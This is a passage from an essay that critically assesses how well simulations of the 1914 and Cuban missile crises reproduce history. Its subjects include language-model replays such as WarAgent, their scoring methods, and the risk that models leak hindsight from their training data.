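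Zinnes (1966), in *A Comparison of Hostile Behavior of Decision-Makers in Simulate and Historical Data*, looked for general patterns instead of re-enacting the crisis. The simulated data came from earlier runs of the same game, which Richard Brody had used to study the spread of nuclear weapons. The historical data came from the diplomatic papers of 1914, which are unusually complete. New governments in Germany, Austria and Russia published the papers to discredit their predecessors, and Britain and France later felt compelled to publish theirs. Zinnes tested the same hypotheses on both sets, including that governments see more threat from the opposing alliance than from their own, and that a government that perceives hostility also expresses it.

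When the simulation supported a hypothesis about expressed hostility, the documents of 1914 nearly always did too. But Zinnes used a ready-made index of hostility for the simulation, while for 1914 she could only count hostile statements. When she counted hostile statements in the simulation as well, most of the support for these hypotheses disappeared. She could not explain why, and called the results only suggestive. Hermann and Hermann also point out that one of her findings for 1914 held for the five great powers but was no longer statistically significant once she added Serbia, whose government left almost no documents.

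Even a clear result would have tested the game only weakly, because people in nearly any conflict are more hostile to their enemies than to their friends. *Reliability and Validity of Some Patterns of International Interaction* (1969) compared two series of runs and found that only 2 of 21 correlations differed by 0.20 or more. The game's results were therefore repeatable, but they could have been wrong in the same way each time.

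### Two ways of replaying 1962

In November 2022, students, staff and guest experts at the University of Leicester replayed the missile crisis to mark its 60th anniversary. Hunter (2022), in *Reflections on Simulating the Cuban Missile Crisis on the 60th Anniversary*, reports that the players knew which crisis it was. The organisers limited their communication to telegrams and meetings that took time to arrange, as in 1962. They also included a full Cuban team, which played the superpowers off against each other and finished the year with more prestige and independence than Cuba really gained. The players thought afterwards that Cuba could not have kept this advantage for long, because its double-dealing had destroyed other countries' trust.

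The Leicester game did not end as the real crisis did. A single game with mostly inexperienced players is little evidence of how likely such an ending really was, but it shows that players who know the historical outcome don't always reproduce it. It also shows how much the ending depends on which governments take part, since a replay with only two could never have ended in a Cuban success.

Computer replays of the crisis go back at least to 1970, when Robert Smith published a simulation of Kennedy's decision-making. Anyone who writes the rules by hand knows how the crisis ended and can adjust them until the simulated president chooses the blockade. A match with 1962 then mostly reflects the programmer's reading of history. Running the rules unchanged on another crisis would be a stricter test.

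### WarAgent: a world war every time

Language models let researchers replay a crisis without writing rules for each leader. In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) used three models, all since superseded, to play eight countries in 1914. Each country's profile covered its leadership, forces, resources, history, policy and public mood. In each round, a country could wait, mobilise, send messages, declare war, or make and break treaties. A second model checked every move for errors of form and logic. Hua and colleagues disguised the countries' names and altered minor facts so that the models would not simply repeat what had happened.

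The researchers ran the game seven times with each model and compared the situation after six rounds with that of early August 1914. The war score is the number of wars that appear in both the simulation and the historical list, divided by the number that appear in either. The mobilisation score is calculated the same way, and the alliance score measures how similarly the countries divide into camps in the simulation and in history.

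| Model | Alliances | Wars | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78 | 55 | 92 |
| Claude 2 | 61 | 17 | 98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 8 | 78 |

A world war broke out in every run of the 1914 simulation. With GPT-4, Austria-Hungary always fought Serbia and Russia, and Germany always fought Russia. France and Germany went to war in five of seven runs, but Britain and Germany in only one. With GPT-3.5, matching the outcome meant almost nothing, because the wars made no sense. In one, Britain fought France and Russia, and France fought the United States. In a version set in 1939, GPT-3.5 again produced a world war every time but matched none of the three wars on the historical list.

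The high scores for mobilisation mean even less. Hua and colleagues count every country except the United States as having mobilised by early August 1914, so a program that always mobilised all eight would score 88. In one variant, they told GPT-4 only that it was a sunny day and nothing special had happened. All eight countries had still mobilised by the fifth round, so this variant would have scored almost as well on mobilisation as the replay of July 1914.

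The list of wars also wrongly omits an important one. Britain declared war on Germany on 4 August 1914, the last day of the period that Hua and colleagues set out to cover. One run they describe contained all five listed wars and Britain's war with Germany. Their formula would give that run 83 instead of 100 because it counts Britain's war, which really happened, as an error.

The simulation produced no war in three runs of the sunny day scenario. War followed in one of three runs that began with a naval incident between Britain and Germany, and in two of three that began with fighting between Austria-Hungary and Russia. The models' instructions mattered at least as much as these events. The standard instructions told the models they were playing a virtual war game and should try to win and survive. When Hua and colleagues advised caution instead, no country declared war in ten rounds, and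 when they encouraged aggression, countries declared war in the first round. As with Elbaum and Panter's prompts, a small change of wording could decide the outcome.

The countries' military strength, by contrast, hardly mattered. Hua and colleagues cut Germany's army from 890,000 soldiers to 300,000 and its navy by a similar proportion, and in other runs tripled France's forces. Germany still entered the war at about the same point, and France was no more willing to declare war. Real German leaders in 1914, who had to plan for a war on two fronts, probably would not have ignored such changes.

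Hua and colleagues measured accuracy only on periods of war, namely 1914, 1939 and the Warring States of ancient China. A simulation that always produced war would have got the main outcome right in all three, just as one that never escalates gets a perfect score on crises between nuclear powers. A better comparison would have included the 1911 crisis over Morocco, when France and Germany confronted each other with much the same alliances as in 1914 but did not go to war. It would have been impressive if the standard version of WarAgent had produced peace in 1911 and war in 1914.

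### Thirteen days from a script

*From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a replay of 1962 whose result was "consistent with historical reality". One language model designs the experiment, others review the design, and another component creates simulated American and Soviet governments, which then play through the crisis day by day. Over the thirteen days the estimated chance of peace rose overall, and the run ended in a peaceful settlement with tense relations.

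This run had little chance of ending differently. Before each day's decisions, the director checks whether events have departed from the storyline. If they have, it injects what Guo and colleagues call a correction event, which brings them back. When a run stays close to history under these rules, we can conclude that the corrections work, but not what the simulated leaders would have done without them.

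Guo and colleagues also changed their request to the system after seeing results. They first asked it only to reproduce the crisis. Their final request listed the influences to study and asked for one set of conditions that would reconstruct the events as accurately as possible. That is a reasonable way to develop software, but it means the final run was not a test, and the researchers had no second crisis to try the finished version on.

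Some of the inputs do not fit the history either. In the conditions meant to reproduce 1962, the screenwriter model rated American strategic nuclear strength at 0.9 and Soviet strength at 0.85. A simulated Khrushchev who withdrew when the two sides were nearly equal was not responding to the American superiority that may have influenced the real one.

Guo and colleagues compared what the simulated governments did with a list of historical actions on ten dates. The replay scored 53.5 out of 100 with Sentence-BERT, a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers and measures how close they are, and 72.5 when rated by GPT-5 mini, the model that also supervised the run. The researchers then forced the simulated Kennedy to take a hard line throughout. American and Soviet forces fought on 23 and 24 October and the crisis ended in a limited conflict, yet this version scored 50.9 with Sentence-BERT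 and 66.3 with GPT-5 mini.

Scores for other versions of the system help to interpret these numbers. Guo and colleagues removed parts of it and had GPT-5 mini rate the results:

| Version of the replay | GPT-5 mini's score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.5 |
| Kennedy forced to take a hard line | 66.3 |
| Actors without emotions or specialist knowledge | 63.2 |
| No feedback to the screenwriter | 59.6 |
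| No director | 51.4 |
| Actors with identity labels only | 42.1 |

Actors who know little more than their own names score 42, so the useful part of the scale runs from about 42 to 72. The version that ended in fighting scores four-fifths of the way up that range, higher than several versions in which nobody told Kennedy to be aggressive. A government therefore could not use this score to learn whether a crisis would end in shooting.

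Similarity scores are higher when two sentences are about the same things, so an order to blockade Cuba can score close to an order to bomb it, because both mention the island, the missiles and the president. Averaging over ten dates also hides such differences, because a run can resemble history on eight days and start a war on the ninth. A more useful method would be to sort each decision into categories fixed in advance, such as wait, blockade, strike or offer a trade, and report each decision separately.

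The list of historical actions also has faults. Most entries describe what the Americans did, so the Soviet side is tested much less. The entry for 24 October repeats the old account that Soviet ships turned back at the blockade line. A simulated Khrushchev who recalled them a day earlier, as the real one did, would therefore lose marks.

The simulation can produce war if its inputs change. In a related exercise, Guo and colleagues ran all 243 combinations of five influences. About 80 per cent ended in peace, usually with tension, while 12 per cent ended in a local war and 8 per cent in total war. These percentages are shares of the settings the researchers chose to try, so they don't estimate the risk of war in October 1962. Guo and colleagues describe the system as "not a predictive engine" and want people to supervise any real-world use of it.

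### Sixty game trees

Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, had language models build the missile crisis as a game tree. The two sides take turns, and on each turn the model playing the side to move proposes one to three actions. After at most four moves, another model scores every ending for both sides. A conventional program then works backwards from the endings to find the path on which each side makes its best choice, given what the other will do next. Jansen and Pehlke repeated this 60 times and had GPT-5 label each step as escalation, de-escalation, signaling or waiting.

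Of the 60 paths, 56 (93 per cent) ended in de-escalation, and Jansen and Pehlke conclude that the method reliably reproduces the end of the crisis. But a rule that always forecast de-escalation would have matched the 1962 outcome every time.

The individual steps are a harder test, since the real sequence contains an escalation. Jansen and Pehlke took that sequence from a game theorist's account of the crisis: a blockade, a public refusal with private signals, an exchange of assurances and a withdrawal. In the 43 games that lasted four moves, the first step matched in 23, the second in 19, the third in 15 and the last in all 43. If matches at different steps were unrelated, about one game in twelve would have reproduced the whole sequence. Across all the games, 125 of 223 steps matched, or 56 per cent. Guessing "de-escalation" for every step would have matched 103, or 46 per cent.

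In nearly half of the games, the simulated Americans did not open with the escalation that made October 1962 a crisis, and the games ended peacefully anyway. The method probably favours peace, because a player who can see every ending and knows that war scores badly for both sides will avoid it. Real leaders could not see the endings, and the game leaves out accidents and officers who fire without permission. The replay often got single steps wrong, and the 93 per cent figure measures the part that was least likely to fail.

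### Models that already know the ending

Language models are trained on thousands of books and articles about 1914 and 1962, so information about the real outcome can enter a simulation that is supposed to predict it. This problem is called hindsight leakage. If a simulated Khrushchev withdraws his missiles, the model may have weighed the danger, or it may be repeating the history in its training data. The transcript can look the same either way, because a model trained on the outcome can also generate convincing reasons for it.

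In one experiment, Hua and colleagues tried to measure the effect by restoring the real names and telling the models to replicate history. GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, which had differed widely in the disguised game, now gave nearly identical results. All three scored 97 for alliances by the second round and always kept the United States neutral, and their results hardly varied from run to run. Such uniformity is a warning sign of leakage, because models reasoning from the situation would be unlikely to agree so closely. But the experiment does not show how much leakage the names alone would cause, because the names and the instructions were changed together. Measuring that would require a version with real names and the ordinary instructions.

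Leakage can lower a score as well as raise it. When GPT-4 was given the real names, its score for wars fell from 55 to 14, because it listed nearly all the wars of 1914–18 instead of only those declared by early August.

Hua and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on 108 invented examples in which Austria-Hungary did not declare war after the archduke's murder and no world war followed. When they reran the disguised game, a world war still broke out every time. They infer that the simulation does not depend on memory. That is possible, but the invented examples used the real names and the game did not, so the model may never have connected the two. GPT-3.5 had also started world wars between implausible enemies before this training, which suggests that it would have started them whatever it remembered.

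More detailed evidence about leakage comes from outside the study of crises. Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, had language models run a simulated company through successive periods from 1990 onwards. In each period, the company chose what business to enter after a briefing limited to facts known at the time. A model then compared the decision with what had happened and rated how free it was from hindsight. The company's scores rose over six historical periods in all four runs, but higher total scores tended to go with lower ratings for freedom from hindsight (a correlation of −0.58). Ghosh concludes that historical periods cannot show whether the company improved or the model simply drew on more knowledge of recent decades.

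The evidence is limited because the same model played the company and judged it, and the model probably had access to records of the first run during later ones. The study also found a contrary result, which is that in all 24 historical periods the judge rated the company better at recognising the coming change than at choosing where to build. A simulated organisation can therefore recognise what is coming without acting on it. A simulated government might likewise go to war even if the simulation contains traces of the real outcome, so a departure from history does not prove that a replay is free of leakage.

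Ghosh also describes how a briefing can leak information about later events even if every fact in it is properly dated, because the facts may have been chosen with those events in mind. One briefing for 1990 drew attention to a 1989 proposal for linking documents at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The proposal was public, but only somebody who knew it became the World Wide Web would have given it such prominence.

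Hindsight could easily leak into a simulation of October 1962 in the same way. The American missiles in Turkey were no secret, so a briefing for 16 October could properly mention them. But listing them beside the Soviet missiles in Cuba would suggest the eventual trade, a connection that Kennedy apparently missed that day. Researchers could reduce this leakage by drawing briefings from what officials actually received each morning instead of summarizing later histories.

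### Does disguise remove the answer?

Changing the names is the simplest way to keep a model from repeating memorised history, and it helped in WarAgent. With the names changed, models made historical errors, such as allying Britain and France with Germany, and their results varied between runs. This is evidence that they were not just repeating what they had memorised. It is weaker evidence that they failed to identify the war, because a model could recognise the general situation and still get the details wrong.

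A researcher could check whether the model recognised the crisis by asking it, after each run, which historical event the scenario resembled. Hermann and Hermann asked their players almost the same question, and the answers show that it would be better to offer no list of events and to ask when the likeness first came to mind. The model's answer would not be decisive, because it might recognise the case only when prompted, but runs in which it named the right crisis at once would still deserve less weight.

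Some crises are difficult to disguise. A scenario in which a great power discovers nuclear missiles on a small island near its coast, in a country whose government it has tried to overthrow, is recognizable as Cuba even with new names. Moving the missiles to a mountain state with a land border might hide this, but it would make a naval blockade impossible, so the replay would no longer contain Kennedy's main decision. The more thoroughly a researcher disguises a crisis, the less directly the result can be compared with what happened.

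Disguising a crisis also does not remove its lessons from a model's training data. Kahn's escalation ladder and much later writing on managing confrontations drew on October 1962. Even if a model does not recognise the Cuban crisis, it may recommend a limited first step, a private channel and a way for the opponent to save face because it was trained on sixty years of advice based partly on that crisis. Kennedy's advisers did not have that advice.

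Participants can't recall the outcome of an invented crisis with an invented history. Ghosh proposes a fictional period for a narrower purpose, to estimate how often a judge that checks for hindsight raises false alarms. Because a fictional period has no real future, any finding that a company benefited from hindsight must be wrong. A fictional crisis could test the people or models who check replays for leakage in the same way. It could not show whether a simulation predicts real escalation, because there would be no real outcome to compare it with.

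### New crises and old texts

A crisis that began after a model's training data ended is a cleaner test. Training data with nothing after 2024, for example, could not include the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. It would show that earlier crises between them had ended after American mediation, but that isn't leakage, because any analyst knew it at the time. Ghosh recommends testing simulated companies on periods after the training data ended, though the study did not include one.

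Researchers would need to be strict about dates. Ghosh notes that the date a model's knowledge actually ends is often uncertain. A model with internet access could also look up the outcome. The surest method is to run the simulation when a crisis begins and publish the results before it ends, which would make the simulation an ordinary forecast.

The main drawback is the small number of cases. The ICB data average about five crises a year, so a sample of 60 would take about twelve years to collect, and longer if half had to end in war. Developers replace models much faster than that, so hardly anyone would still be using a model by the time researchers could judge its record. Researchers could instead test a fixed method, such as a set of briefings, instructions and scoring rules, and use a newer model with it each year. The record would then describe the method and the series of models used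 with it, not any single model.

Researchers would have far more cases to replay if they trained a model only on texts written before a certain date. Texts written no later than 1945 would not contain the outcome of any crisis since, so researchers could replay dozens of them, including some that led to war and some that ended peacefully. Texts up to 15 October 1962 would not show that Khrushchev gave way, that Kennedy offered a secret trade, or that strategists later built theories on the result.

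Such a model would have its own weaknesses. Less text survives in digital form from earlier periods, and a model trained on little text may reason poorly. In WarAgent, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 could not reliably work out which countries were friends and which were enemies, and a weak historical model might fail in the same way. Modern editions of old books often carry introductions and notes that reveal what happened next, so the collection would need careful cleaning. A model with a 1945 cutoff would also have read almost nothing about nuclear strategy. Researchers would have to explain it in the briefings for a 1960s crisis, and each explanation could introduce something that nobody knew at the time.
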